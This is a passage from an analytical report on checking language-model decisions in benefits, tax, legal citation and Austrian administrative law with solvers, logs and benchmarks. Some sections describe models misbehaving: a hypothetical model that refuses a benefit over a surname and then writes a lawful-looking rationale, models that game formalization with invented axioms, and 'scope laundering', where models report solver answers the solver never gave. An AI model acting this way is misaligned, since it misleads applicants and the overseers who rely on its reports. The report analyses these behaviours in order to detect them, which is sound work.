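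They made all their failing examples this way. They took 50 hearing records, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, and tested each with the original decision and with the opposite one. The solver gave the expected answer every time in four of the categories and 90% of the time for student status. It was less precise in identifying which provision was responsible, with F1 scores from 0.83 for citizenship down to 0.51 for income. The core consistently included the expected provision, so the low scores come from extra provisions, which made up roughly two out of three of those named for income.

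Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's failing examples don't test their claim that their method finds violations even in explanations that "appear reasonable or complete to human readers". Any clerk would spot the error in a letter that grants benefits because the applicant earns too much. A harder test would use real notices that a hearing officer had found legally defective.

The satisfiability test could also accept wrong refusals. Suppose the man had earned only $1,000. The income rule makes people above the limit ineligible but doesn't cover anyone below it, so refusing him doesn't contradict the rule. The reason in the notice doesn't contradict it either, because in the worked example the system encodes that reason as the same if-then rule. To catch the error, the program would also have to encode the notice's factual claim that his income exceeds the limit, which conflicts with his actual income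 of $1,000. The paper describes a notice's conditions as claims to test, but the worked example shows only the if-then rule.

The reversed cases suggest a better test. If granting the benefit contradicts the rules and the facts, then refusing it follows from them. An office could therefore run the solver twice for every letter, once with the decision and once with its opposite:

| Decision | Opposite decision | What it means |
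|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Conflict | The decision follows from the encoded rules and facts |
| No conflict | No conflict | The encoded rules and facts don't settle the case |
| Conflict | No conflict | The opposite decision follows |
| Conflict | Conflict | The rules or facts contradict one another |

The man with $2,678.41 falls in the top row. If he had $1,000, he would fall in the second row, and the office would learn that the reason in its letter doesn't support the refusal.

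Even a decision in the top row may leave the applicant's complaint unexamined. At the hearing, he said he had been told his unemployment benefits wouldn't count as income. Without them, his income would have been $728.11, well below the limit. Another provision counts them, so the county was right. But the system received the total as a fact, so whoever added up the figures had already decided whether the benefits counted, which was the only legal question in his appeal.

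### Checking citations against a graph of judgments

Much of the law is in court judgments, which rarely state it as a list of conditions. *Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) checks a model's arguments about Indian law against a graph of such judgments. IRAC stands for issue, rule, analysis and conclusion, a scheme lawyers use to set out an argument. The graph's nodes are cases, issues, rules, statutory sections and steps in a court procedure. Its arrows show, for example, that one case cites, overrules or conflicts with another.

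The model writes an answer with citations, and a verifier looks them up in a graph. The verifier returns "valid", "invalid" for a case that isn't in the graph, "stale" for a repealed provision, or "conflict" if two of the cited cases disagree and no higher court has resolved the disagreement. If the answer is invalid or stale, the model may revise it up to twice, and the system declines to answer if the second revision also fails. If there is a conflict, the user gets the answer with a warning and both lines of authority, which is much more useful to a lawyer than a confident answer based on one of them.

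In Bose's worked example, a user asks whether he can apply for bail again after a Sessions Court has rejected his application. The model answers that he can go to the High Court under section 439 of the Code of Criminal Procedure but needs fresh grounds or changed circumstances, and it cites a 2004 Supreme Court judgment. The verifier finds the judgment in the graph, with no later case overruling it and no repeal of section 439. It returns "valid" with a confidence of 1.0.

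The lookups in Bose's example check only for existence, overruling and repeal. They don't test whether the judgment supports the answer, although Bose's formal definition of validity requires the path through the graph to support the claim. Bose describes the judgment as requiring fresh grounds after a rejection by a bench of equal rank, but the user wants to go to a higher court. The legal question is whether that requirement also applies there, and a real case cited for the wrong point would still pass these checks.

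The example also shows that the verifier can pass a repealed section when the graph is out of date. India replaced the Code of Criminal Procedure with a new code in July 2024, so for an application in a new case, the answer relies on a repealed section. The verifier passes it because the graph still lists the section as in force. If a genuine judgment is missing from the graph, the verifier rejects it as a possible hallucination. Bose says that "valid" means only that the citations hold up within the collection, not that the answer is legally correct.

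There is very little evidence so far. Bose ran ten questions against a graph of 51 judgments on an ordinary computer, and seven timed out. Of the three that finished, two ended without a verified answer, and one produced two citations, both in the graph. In a separate test, the verifier accepted eight real case names and rejected two invented ones, which shows only that the lookup works.

### Recording which law the model read

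An authority may not want a program to veto the model's arguments, particularly if the formal version of the law is incomplete. It can still insist on knowing which text the model used. Hudson de Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, designed the SAT-Graph API for this purpose. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (de Martim, 2025) describes a model that plans its research freely but can reach the law only through the API, a fixed set of commands, and the system can log every command.

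Suppose someone asks what the opening paragraph of Article 6 of the Brazilian Constitution, which lists social rights, said on 20 May 2001. The model proceeds as follows:

1. It sends the words "Article 6, caput of the Brazilian Constitution" (the caput is the opening paragraph) and gets back a ranked list of provisions with confidence scores. It selects one, which has a permanent identifier.
2. It sends the identifier and the date, and gets back the version in force on that day.
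3. It asks for the official text of that version and writes its answer from it.

An amendment of February 2000 inserted housing into the list between work and leisure, so the text for 2001 includes it and the text for 1999 doesn't. A search engine that ranks passages by similarity could return either version, since the two are almost identical. Here the date determines the version, and the record of that version links to the amendment that produced it, so a reviewer can trace the change.

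A model interprets the question, identifies the provision and writes the answer, so these steps remain uncertain. Once it has chosen an identifier and a date, the same commands on the same database always return the same text. De Martim calls this "Probability Isolation". The retrieval command also accepts a second date, used to retrieve what the database showed at an earlier time. If a later correction changes the law retroactively, an authority reviewing an old refusal can find out both which law now applies to the day of the refusal and what the official could have known then.

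If the database is correct, the log proves which text the model retrieved and which version it was. It can also expose an omission. In the British nationality example, if an agent decides a case that depends on the father and its log shows section 1(3) but not sections 47 and 50, a reviewer can see that the agent never retrieved the rules on who counts as a father. But the log doesn't show that the model understood the retrieved text or used it, since the model might have answered from what it remembered of the law from its training.

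De Martim presents a specification and several worked examples but does not measure how often agents choose the right provision. He also suggests using the log as a check while the agent is still working. The system could reject a plan that omits a date, ask a person to confirm a doubtful reference, or compare the draft answer with the retrieved text.

### When the derivation is not the cause

All these systems can accept a valid derivation that had nothing to do with the model's decision. Suppose a model refuses a benefit because the applicant's surname resembles those of people whom officials refused in the past, then writes a valid derivation of the refusal from the income rule. The solver accepts the derivation, and the refusal letter cites the income rule. *VeriCoT* (2025) checks the model's chain of thought for logical consistency, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the model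 also writes the chain of thought and may leave out the surname.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla give the usual reply, that the explanation has to satisfy the statute whether a predictive model or a fixed set of rules produced the decision. A mathematical proof is likewise valid however its author found it, and human officials sometimes decide on a hunch and work out the reasons afterwards. Whether the law requires an authority to give its real reasons or only adequate ones is a separate question.

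The reply is right when the rules and the facts allow only one outcome. If the man's income really is $2,678.41 and the limit really is $2,082, he isn't entitled to the benefit. An unbiased official would have refused him too, so the surname made no difference to the result.

This approach fails when the law allows more than one outcome. The Madrid schools may choose whether to give priority to foreign pupils. A model could give priority to applicants from one country but not to those from another, and every decision would have a valid derivation. L4L's judge agent can likewise choose within a range of up to three years in prison. A solver that tests both a decision and its opposite will find no conflict with either. The derivation then shows that the choice was lawful in form, but not why the model made it, which the applicant needs to know.

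The reply also assumes that the model presents the facts fairly. A model that has already reached a result can select or slant facts to support it, and the solver will detect no error. Open-textured terms make this easier, since a finding that someone "ought to have known" is hard to disprove.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) gave models premises in English and asked whether a conclusion followed. When a model translated the premises into a formal language and wrote the proof in one step, it rarely distorted the translation to make the proof work, even under conditions designed to encourage this. Splitting the work into two steps didn't prevent unfaithful results. GPT-5 invented extra axioms while writing the proof, and DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises before the proof began. The study used general logic problems and older models, so the frequencies are weak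 evidence about legal work today, but the two kinds of error need different safeguards.

A program can catch invented axioms by comparing the proof with the translation from the earlier step. An authority that publishes its rules in advance can also reject any derivation that uses an unlisted rule. This safeguard seems worthwhile because *Know Your Limits* found that models added their own assumptions to formal legal text. Mistranslated premises are harder to catch, and Kim and colleagues found that a second language model acting as a judge did not detect them. In a benefits case, the equivalent error is a misstated fact, which somebody has to check against the documents.

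Letting the model try again increases the chance that a wrong argument passes. When L4L's solver finds a conflict, it sends the conflicting constraints back for revision, and repeats this until the argument passes or no candidate provisions remain. If a wrong argument has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, in three attempts and about 40% in ten. Revision is useful for correcting genuine errors, but the system should keep every rejected version so that a reviewer can investigate what changed between attempts, such as the weight of the drugs.

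An authority can also test for hidden causes directly by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the decision. L4L alters legally relevant facts, such as a defendant's age, to test whether the system responds to them. An office could instead run the same application twice with different surnames, and repeat this for enough applications to rule out random variation between runs. If the decisions differ systematically, the surname is affecting them, even if the solver accepted every derivation.

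## Measuring what the structure gains and what it costs

An office can compare a system's decisions on the same case under two surnames without knowing which decision is right. Most other tests need an answer key, and researchers often report the results as one accuracy figure. An office choosing a system also needs to know how many cases it decides, how often those decisions are wrong, whether a second run gives the same answer, whether the stated reasons are sound, and how much work it takes to write the rules and keep them current.

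### What to measure

The results that Jurayj and colleagues report for GPT-5 on 100 tax amounts show how far these measures can diverge:

| How the system reached an answer | Right | Wrong | Refused | Coverage | Wrong among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | 100% | 24% |
| Two direct answers that had to agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | 82% | 11% |
| Model wrote the rules and facts in Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 | 66% | 20% |
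| Experts wrote the rules, model wrote the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 | 95% | 9% |

The third system refuses a third of the cases and still gets one in five of the rest wrong, so a high refusal rate does not show that a system is reliable. The second system uses no formal rules. It runs the model twice and refuses if the answers differ, which removes 15 of the 24 errors. If only the formal system could refuse, a gain that a second run could have produced would be attributed to the structure. Expert rules still give 13 more correct answers than two direct runs, but the error rate among decided cases is nearly the same.

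Repeated runs also measure consistency. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), which draws on Column Tax's tests for its own tax software, runs each model four times at each setting. It reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs is right, and pass^k, the chance that all of them are. If a model gets a return right 90% of the time, independently on each run, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is about 66%. An authority should look at pass^k, because each applicant gets one decision and people with the same facts should get the same one.

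A system should also distinguish legally material differences between cases from irrelevant ones. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests this by altering criminal cases in pairs. The answer should stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as one in the defendant's wealth or in style, but should change after a material one, such as from intent to negligence.

Neither measure is enough by itself. A system that refuses every permit is perfectly stable under irrelevant changes. Chen and colleagues' formula for material changes counts any change of answer as a success, even to another wrong answer. They therefore also score whether the model names the correct statutes.

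Most benchmarks give the model every fact it needs, which real applicants rarely do. Columbia University's DAPLab withholds some of the facts in its tax cases. The model can get them only by asking a simulated taxpayer, who answers the specific question and volunteers nothing. The group scores the final result separately from the fields that accountants marked as important. This is sensible because two errors can cancel out and leave the right total on a return with wrong entries.

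The cost of building the rules is the hardest figure to find. Jurayj and colleagues warn that their results with expert rules aren't directly comparable with the others because of the extra human work, but they don't say how much that work cost. The cost per case depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that a structure costs €300,000 to build, lasts five years and needs €60,000 of updates a year. An office with 10,000 cases a year would pay €12 per case, and an office with 500 would pay €240.

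### When the model writes the rules for each case

Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, assembled 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Housing questions make up 85% of them. A model either answers directly or writes a Prolog program, with both the rules and the facts, for a solver to run. The main results come from small sets of hard tasks and eight general-purpose models from 2025. These are the scores for GPT-5.1, one of the best overall:

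| Task | Hard cases | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 35 | 16 | 44 | 33 |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 28 | 40 | 52 |
| Claims about tax, true or false | 30 | 54 | 20 | 29 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 72 | 66 | 61 |
| Housing questions, yes or no | 78 | 18 | 41 | 47 |

The first two rows give the percentage of right answers. The others give macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. Because there are so few cases, most of the 95% confidence intervals extend 10 to 20 points on either side of the score.

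Using Prolog improved results on amounts but worsened them on claims about tax, and no model was consistently the best. Including solved examples in the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI's o3 got 91% of the baggage fees right with examples and 19% without them.

Two choices in building the benchmark bias the comparison in opposite directions. Dou and colleagues discarded a task if two attempts produced no working program with the right answer, which favours Prolog. They then drew the hard tasks from those where o3, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed at least once with Prolog, which disfavours it. They did not select tasks based on failures of direct answers. The table is therefore a poor guide to how the methods would compare on an office's ordinary cases.

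The scoring also counts an unusable output as wrong, and on yes/no tasks it records the opposite of the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7 on immigration appeals when it answered directly and 63 when it wrote Prolog. Guessing would score about 50, so the 7 is probably due to answers in a format the scorer couldn't parse. An office would pass such cases to a person, which lowers coverage but doesn't produce a wrong decision.

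The immigration benchmark also differs from an office's real caseload. Only 20% of the 6,483 appeals collected had succeeded, but the researchers balanced the test set so that half did. Dismissing every appeal would be right 80% of the time on the original files but 50% on the benchmark. The Prolog template also dismisses an appeal unless the program can prove every condition for accepting it, so the applicant loses if the model omits a fact needed for that proof.

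Dou and colleagues' error analysis, probably the most useful part for a builder, covers cases where GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing, at least 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. For tax amounts, the largest group, 42% to 52%, came from getting facts wrong, such as a person's filing status. For baggage, at least three-quarters were numerical, such as miscounting bags. A published structure would fix most of the housing errors but not the misread tax facts.

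### Letting an agent search the statute

Models can also benefit from help other than formal rules. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) stored the statute as a file that an agent could search with ordinary text commands, instead of putting the whole text in the prompt. The agent could also run calculations in Python. The paper tested nine models on the hard cases from DeonticBench, except those on housing.

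With Terminus-KIRA, a program that gives the model its tools and prompts it with questions before it submits an answer, GPT-5.2's score on tax amounts rose from 30% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 36% to 54%, and GPT-5.1 from 54% to 69%. GPT-5.2's best score with Prolog on the same 35 tax cases was 28%. So search and a calculator helped this model more than writing a Prolog program from scratch, at least on cases chosen because Prolog had failed on them.

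Dou and colleagues conclude that the agent set-up helps the commercial models and harms open-weight ones, but the open-weight results were mixed. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11% on tax amounts. The largest model in that family, Qwen3.5-397B, rose from 53% to 77%, the highest tax score in the study, while its baggage score fell from 19% to zero. With Terminus-KIRA, a quarter of the open-weight models' runs hit the ten-minute limit and counted as wrong, against fewer than 2% for the commercial models, so part of the drop in scores may come from slow computing rather than poor reasoning.

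The search log records which passages the agent opened, much like the log in de Martim's system for Brazilian law, but it doesn't contain a rule that a second person could run. The set-up can also use many tokens. Qwen3.5-122B used about 401,000 per case in a simpler version of the program, roughly four times as many as the commercial models.

### Checking for memorised answers

SARA, the set of tax cases behind many of these figures, has been public since 2020, so a model may have seen the answers in training. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by asking models to pick the original wording of a SARA case from among close paraphrases. After correction for guessing and for a preference for certain answer positions, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, GPT-5.1 at least 47% and GPT-4o at least 25%.

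Recognising a text doesn't prove that a model remembers the answer, so they also changed the test. They altered numbers in the statutes, numbers in the cases, or both, and updated the Prolog versions to match. In the Prolog method, the model wrote only the facts, and experts' rules did the rest. Averaging the published scores of all twelve models gives these percentages of right answers:

| Task | Direct, original | Direct, changed | Prolog, original | Prolog, changed |
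|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 58 | 50 | 83 | 80 |
| Claims that involve calculation | 93 | 78 | 94 | 92 |
| Claims that involve no calculation (changed wording only) | 89 | 88 | 79 | 79 |

Kordjamshidi's group takes this as evidence that memorised data had substantially inflated the accuracy of the direct answers. The tax amounts support that view only modestly. If a model were repeating remembered amounts, new tax rules should make those amounts wrong. When only the rules changed, direct accuracy fell by two points on average, and by three to six points for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Average accuracy with Prolog fell by three points.

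Accuracy on the claims fell more sharply, but that test had also become harder, because many of the new false claims state an amount only 1% to 5% away from the true one. On the versions with both kinds of change, GPT-4o judged more of the claims correctly than GPT-5 did (80% against 73%), which is odd for a test of calculation, since GPT-4o worked out far fewer of the amounts correctly (15% against 74%).

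The evidence that expert rules help with amounts is much firmer. GPT-5.1's direct score was one point below its Prolog score on the original amounts, but 11 points below on the changed amounts (66% against 77%). However, the comparison favours the solver, because the answer key comes from the same hand-coded rules that the solver uses. The solver's stability under new rules also depends on someone having already updated the code correctly, which is a large part of the work in a real office.

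### When an answer only looks formal

*Know Your Limits* measures whether a model's answer matches what the Z3 solver would have returned. The task is to decide whether a statement follows from a clause in a non-disclosure agreement, contradicts it or does neither. The model translates the clause and the statement into logic. Then either Z3 gives the answer, or the researchers tell the model to run Z3 and report the result.

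All five models sometimes gave an answer that the solver did not produce when it was run. The researchers call this "scope laundering". It happened in 15% of cases with the open model GPT-OSS-120B and in 53% with Qwen2.5-72B (29% excluding translations that didn't run). An office that stored only the model's answer would have a trace that looked like a proof but wasn't one. A simple fix is for the office's own software to run the solver and store its output.

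Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time with a plain prompt, 83% when it reported an answer from the formal version, and 75% when the answer came from the solver. The formal version also helped Qwen and Llama, but it lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 68% to 64% and GPT-OSS's by less than a point. The solver's answers always scored lower than the model's own answers from the same formal version.

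### Why the findings conflict

These results differ, and the type of task explains much of the difference. In both DeonticBench and the tests by Kordjamshidi and colleagues, the solver does better on amounts, which require many exact steps. The direct answer does better on claims about tax, especially those that depend on a concept such as who counts as a dependant. Housing is the exception, but a direct score of 18 on yes/no questions is so far below guessing that the selection of failures probably distorts it.

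Who writes the rules also makes a difference. In the study by Jurayj and colleagues, GPT-5 did far better with experts' rules than with its own. Kordjamshidi and colleagues summarise the same study as showing no gain in right answers from Prolog, but the figures they list under expert rules, such as 50 right and 2 wrong for GPT-5, come from a stricter test that required two different translations to agree. With expert rules alone, Prolog produced ten more right answers.

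Much of the solver's low accuracy in *Know Your Limits* comes from how it was scored. For DeepSeek, 24% of the programs were still unusable after three rounds of repair, and each counted as an error. The solver was right in about 59% of the cases it could decide, compared with 45% of all cases. Even 59% is below the plain prompt's accuracy, so the translations were often wrong as well.

DeonticBench and DAR report very different direct scores for GPT-5.1, and the reason is not obvious. On the hard tax amounts, the model scored 16% in DeonticBench and 54% in DAR. On baggage fees, it scored 28% and 86%. The DAR runs had the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, which would normally lower a score. The 38-point gap on tax is more than twice the 15 points that GPT-5.1 gained from searching the statute. An authority should therefore give little weight to a small difference between methods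 until it has repeated the test on its own cases.

All of these models are also at least one generation old. In the more recent test by Han and colleagues, GPT-6 still did far better on tax returns with a program than by itself, so the advantage remains for calculations.

### The trade-off between flexibility and verifiability

The contract study gives a rough measure of what strict checking loses. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, 89 (22%) had conclusions that the original annotators had accepted but that no longer followed from the text. In one example, an agreement covers information in whatever form someone discloses or records it. Most readers would include a spoken remark, but a solver can neither prove nor disprove that it is covered, because the clause doesn't state that speech is a form of disclosure.

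An office can send such a case to a person, which lowers coverage, or write the missing assumption into the structure, which binds every later case. If it lets the model fill the gap without stating the assumption, nobody can check it.

*Know Your Limits* proposes a way to involve a person that takes less work. The solver would search for the smallest set of added assumptions that would settle the case, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. Nobody has tested this yet, and lawyers won't always agree. The study's two annotators, trained in formal reasoning, gave the same label to only 81% of the examples. But the lawyer would answer one narrow question, and the office could record the answer and its date.

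The choice looks different for each of the main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Coverage | Typical error | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning: the model reads the law and decides | Nearly every case, unless the office adds a rule for refusing | A missed exception or a wrong amount in a convincing text | A lawyer who works through the case again |
| Checked reasoning: the model argues and a program tests the argument | Lower, because failed arguments go to a person | A valid argument from a wrong or slanted fact | The program, for steps that don't follow; a caseworker with the file, for the facts |
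| Model-supplied facts with fixed rules | High where data settle the conditions; low where terms are open | A misread fact, or one that the vocabulary can't express | The applicant, if the office shows them the values |
| Fixed rules with structured input, such as an online form | Every case that the form foresees | A mistake in the rule, repeated for everyone; a misunderstood question | Anyone who tests the published rule; the applicant, for their own entries |

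The last arrangement has an unfair advantage in some benchmarks. *TaxCalcBench* sets the score of ordinary tax software at 100% because Column Tax's engine verified the test answers. Such a test can show how far a model falls short of the engine but can't reveal errors in the engine.

### Deciding more cases or refusing more

Whether an office should prefer a system that frequently refuses to decide depends on what happens to the refused cases. In an invented example, two systems each receive 10,000 applications. Officials decide the cases each system refuses and get 5% of them wrong.

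| | High coverage | High refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Applications the system decides | 9,500 | 6,000 |
| Wrong among those | 380 (4%) | 60 (1%) |
| Applications left to officials | 500 | 4,000 |
| Wrong among those (5%) | 25 | 200 |
| Total wrong | 405 | 260 |

The cautious system makes 60 mistakes itself, compared with 380 for the other system, but it prevents only 145 errors across the whole office. It also gives officials 3,500 more files, or about 24 for each error avoided.

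The result reverses if officials make more mistakes. The two totals are equal when officials get about 9.1% of their cases wrong. At 20%, roughly the rate that Bench-Capon reports for a Dutch welfare law, the cautious system makes 860 wrong decisions and the other makes 480. Refused cases are also likely to be harder than average, so an office shouldn't assume its usual error rate for them. The delay affects people with unusual circumstances, who may need the money just as urgently.

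### Would an accurate enough model make the structure unnecessary?

In June 2026, general-purpose models were still some way from that point. The best model answered 71.7% of questions correctly on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which covers the federal food benefits that California runs as CalFresh. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark as saturated, so the figure is a weak guide to later models.

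People who expect the structure to become unnecessary can point to the trend in accuracy. In the tests by Kordjamshidi and colleagues, direct accuracy on the original tax amounts rose from 10% for GPT-4o to 81% for Gemini 3 Pro, while accuracy with the solver rose only from 82% to 88%. If that continues, the structure will soon add nothing to accuracy, and an office will still have to pay to update it after every amendment. On conceptual claims, direct answers are already about ten points more accurate, so an office that used the solver for 10,000 such questions would get roughly 1,000 more of them wrong. A family at risk of wrongly losing its benefits may reasonably prefer a correct decision to a wrong one with a derivation it can check. Offices also rely on human officials, whose reasoning nobody can replay.

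The opposing argument is that people need to know whether their own decision is right, and a system's overall accuracy can't show them that. If a model is right 99% of the time, 100 of 10,000 applicants still get a wrong answer, and none of them can tell from the accuracy figure that they are among the 100. The errors may also fall on one group. If all 100 affect the 500 applicants with foreign birth certificates, that group's error rate is 20%, though overall accuracy is still 99%. With a published structure, an applicant can point to a condition and argue that the office misread it or used the wrong value. Jurayj and colleagues add that the program's steps actually produced the answer.

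An accuracy test presupposes a right answer, but someone must first decide what an open-textured term means. If the model decides, a routine software update could change the reading for every applicant without anyone deciding to, whereas an office that changes a published rule has to do so openly.

Some of these concerns can be addressed without a formal structure. An office can compare error rates between groups, keep using one version of a model, and run paired tests like those of Chen and colleagues on any system. These precautions would help a lot with equal treatment but much less with contestability, because an applicant can't learn from a statistical test which step in their own case was wrong.

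Accountability is therefore a strong argument for formal structure where data can settle the conditions and the structure actually produces the decision. The argument is weaker where a vague concept decides the case, because the derivation then rests on a single finding such as "dependant: yes", and the applicant needs the reasons for that finding. In those cases, an office that accepts a ten-point loss of accuracy to get a formal derivation gains little accountability.

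Better models would also make structures easier to build and maintain. GPT-6 turned the US tax forms into a program that was nearly always right in one pass. If this result carries over to other laws, the maintenance work that critics object to will shrink as models improve, though people will still have to check the translation and settle the open terms.

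## Giving reasons and allowing appeal against an automated decision

A derivation helps an applicant challenge a decision only if the authority discloses it and someone has to respond to the challenge. Administrative law covers both, though the details differ between countries. An authority generally must have a legal basis, establish the relevant facts, give reasons, be identifiable as the body responsible, and accept review by a superior or a court. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, requires authorities to investigate the facts on their own initiative and to attach reasons to written decisions. The Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons in a similar way.

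### What a trace can supply

Austria's parliament has just voted to let authorities issue decisions that no official has approved. APA-OTS's *QR-Code statt Zettelwirtschaft* (2026), a press release presenting the government's case, gives the example of a Ms M., who receives an automated notice for her sewer fee. Suppose, with invented figures, that her town charges €3 per square metre of "usable floor area" and the building register lists 140 square metres for her house, including a 20-square-metre garage. Her notice is for 140 × €3 = €420. If a garage isn't usable floor area, she owes €360.

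| What the law asks for | What a trace can supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The fee rule and the version in force on that date | Whether the encoded rule matches the law |
| Relevant facts | 140 square metres, from the building register | Whether the register is right, and whether somebody should have looked further |
| Reasons | The calculation, 140 × €3 = €420 | Why a garage counts as usable floor area |
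| Responsible authority | The town's name and who approved the program | Whether the town really controls the program |
| Review | A record that an official or a court can replay | A person with the power to change the result |

How much an authority has to explain depends on the decision. A routine decision that follows established practice needs few reasons, and one line of arithmetic is probably enough for most of Ms M.'s neighbours. Ms M. needs more than that because her complaint is about the word "usable".

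A trace also covers only one run of the program. If the register counts garages as floor area for 800 houses, each trace looks correct on its own, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares them. A reviewer therefore needs records that start before the first decision and continue after it. They should show who chose to automate the fee, which tests the program failed, who approved each version, how often officials later overturned its results, and how the town responded.

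### When generated reasons count as reasons

A letter written by a language model can give valid reasons that did not affect the result, as in the earlier example of the applicant's surname. Whether the letter satisfies the duty to give reasons depends on who made the decision.

If the authority sends out the model's decision without a real check, the letter probably doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons. The duty exists so that the applicant and the court can see what the authority relied on, and a generated explanation can't show them that. But if an official checks the draft against the file and the law and then adopts it, the reasons become the official's own, even if the wording stays the same. A court can then review them like any other reasons, without knowing how the model produced the draft.

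A fixed structure can also make the decision, with the model only rewriting the derivation in readable prose. The reasons in the letter then come from the derivation, and a program can check the letter against it, much as the CalFresh checker compares a notice with the regulations.

An official's approval is useful only if the official has checked the draft. People tend to trust what a computer gives them, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong result look more reliable. An official who approves 300 drafts in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read a file, yet the signature looks the same as it would after a careful check. To find out whether officials check drafts carefully, an authority can record how long they spend on each one and how often they make changes. It can also warn them that some drafts will contain deliberate errors, and count how many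 they catch.

A British asylum case from July 2026 may show what happens when nobody checks AI output. The Home Office had refused the claim of a woman who fled forced child marriage and severe violence. According to epicenter.works, an Austrian digital-rights organisation, an Upper Tribunal judge found that the refusal relied on a country policy document that appears never to have existed. The judge noted that the refusal letter bore the hallmarks of AI-generated text and suggested that the reference was likely a hallucination. This has not been confirmed, but the judge warned that it would be an extremely serious failing by the department if it were.

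A simple safeguard would have caught the reference, whoever wrote it. The Home Office issues its own country policy documents, so a program could check citations against a list of them and block any letter that cites a document not on the list. This check would miss a genuine document cited for something it doesn't contain. Someone has to read the document to catch that, and a page number in the letter makes this easier.

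### What Austria's § 18a requires

Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG) governs most dealings between people and authorities unless a special law sets its own procedure. At present, § 18(3) requires an official to approve every written decision, even when a computer produces thousands of them. Special laws already allow some exceptions, and the new § 18a creates a general one.

The National Council, the lower house, passed the reform on 23 September 2026, with the governing parties in favour and the Freedom Party (FPÖ) and the Greens against. APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the Federal Council, the upper house, approved it on 8 October. Under the bill, the new provisions take effect at the end of the day the government officially publishes them, so § 18a could not have been in force before the Federal Council's vote.

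An authority may automate decisions only in matters that a regulation names as suitable. The highest authority responsible for the subject issues that regulation. If it hasn't named a matter, the authority that handles the cases can do so in its own regulation. The authority handling the cases must then announce on its website which matters it automates, and it may automate only proceedings that begin after the announcement.

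The table combines the bill's wording with the government's explanatory notes. The wording comes from Parlament Österreich's *Textgegenüberstellung*, which prints the old and new law side by side, and the notes come from Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*.

| Requirement | How the government explains it |
|---|---|
| The matter is suitable, given its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology | Mass procedures that the law largely determines are the obvious candidates |
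| Sufficient technical traceability | For machine learning, this includes the training data |
| A documented test phase before use | Another competent authority, or a superior one, may run the tests |
| Power to intervene | The authority can stop a run and pass the case to an official, as far as the technology allows |
| Ongoing checks of legality | Officials review samples, not every decision |
| A label | The letter states that the decision is fully automated and carries the authority's electronic signature |

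The test phase, the power to intervene, traceability and the ongoing checks are all meant to give the authority a "determining influence" over the process. Austria's Constitutional Court set this standard in 1987, when it accepted computer-generated decisions. The court required that the authority named on the letter had actually caused the decision and could control how the computer produced it, but the decision did not have to originate in the mind of a particular official.

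Traceability here is a weaker requirement than being able to trace an individual decision. For machine learning, the notes require an authority to have enough information to make a well-founded forecast of the system's results. An authority could meet that standard by showing that its model usually calculates fees correctly, even if it could not explain how the model arrived at €420 for Ms M.

The notes also describe a plain-language summary that would accompany every automated decision, but the bill itself does not require one. Nor does § 18a require the letter to list the values the system used or the version of the rules. The AVG's general rules still apply, so the letter must explain how to object.

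Violations have different consequences. If no regulation or special law covers the matter, or the signature is missing, there is no valid decision. If the town skipped the test phase, the decision is unlawful but still becomes binding unless Ms M. objects in time. She can check the signature, but she can't tell from the letter whether anybody tested the program.

### Rule sets, language models and discretion

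The wording of § 18a covers both a table of fees and a language model. Only the notes distinguish between rule-based systems and machine learning. A rule-based system's result for any given input is fixed in advance, so an official who approves the program has in effect approved every decision it will make. According to the notes, that approval can satisfy the Constitutional Court's standard. The notes acknowledge that with machine learning, the authority often cannot trace or exactly predict a result, and factors outside the law may influence it unnoticed. Such systems are not excluded, but according to the notes they should undergo more testing and stricter controls.

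This distinction is a good legal argument for a decision structure. Austrian courts developed their standard for programs that leave the staff operating them no choice, and a published rule set meets that description. A system in which a model reads the papers and fixed rules calculate the fee falls in between. The town's approval covers the rate of €3 and the multiplication, but not the model's reading of "140" from a scanned plan. The town would have to test the model's reading separately and show Ms M. the value.

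According to the notes, a system normally may not keep changing how it produces results while in use. When the law changes or a court interprets it differently, the authority must approve and test the adapted system again. For a fee table, this might mean changing one row and rerunning the test cases. The authority must also be able to trace any new training data if the system is a model.

§ 18a can also cover decisions that involve discretion. The notes explain that discretion and open-textured terms do not in themselves rule out automation, and cite legal writers who would allow it if the authority fixes in advance how it will use its discretion. German law is stricter. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Germany allows a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

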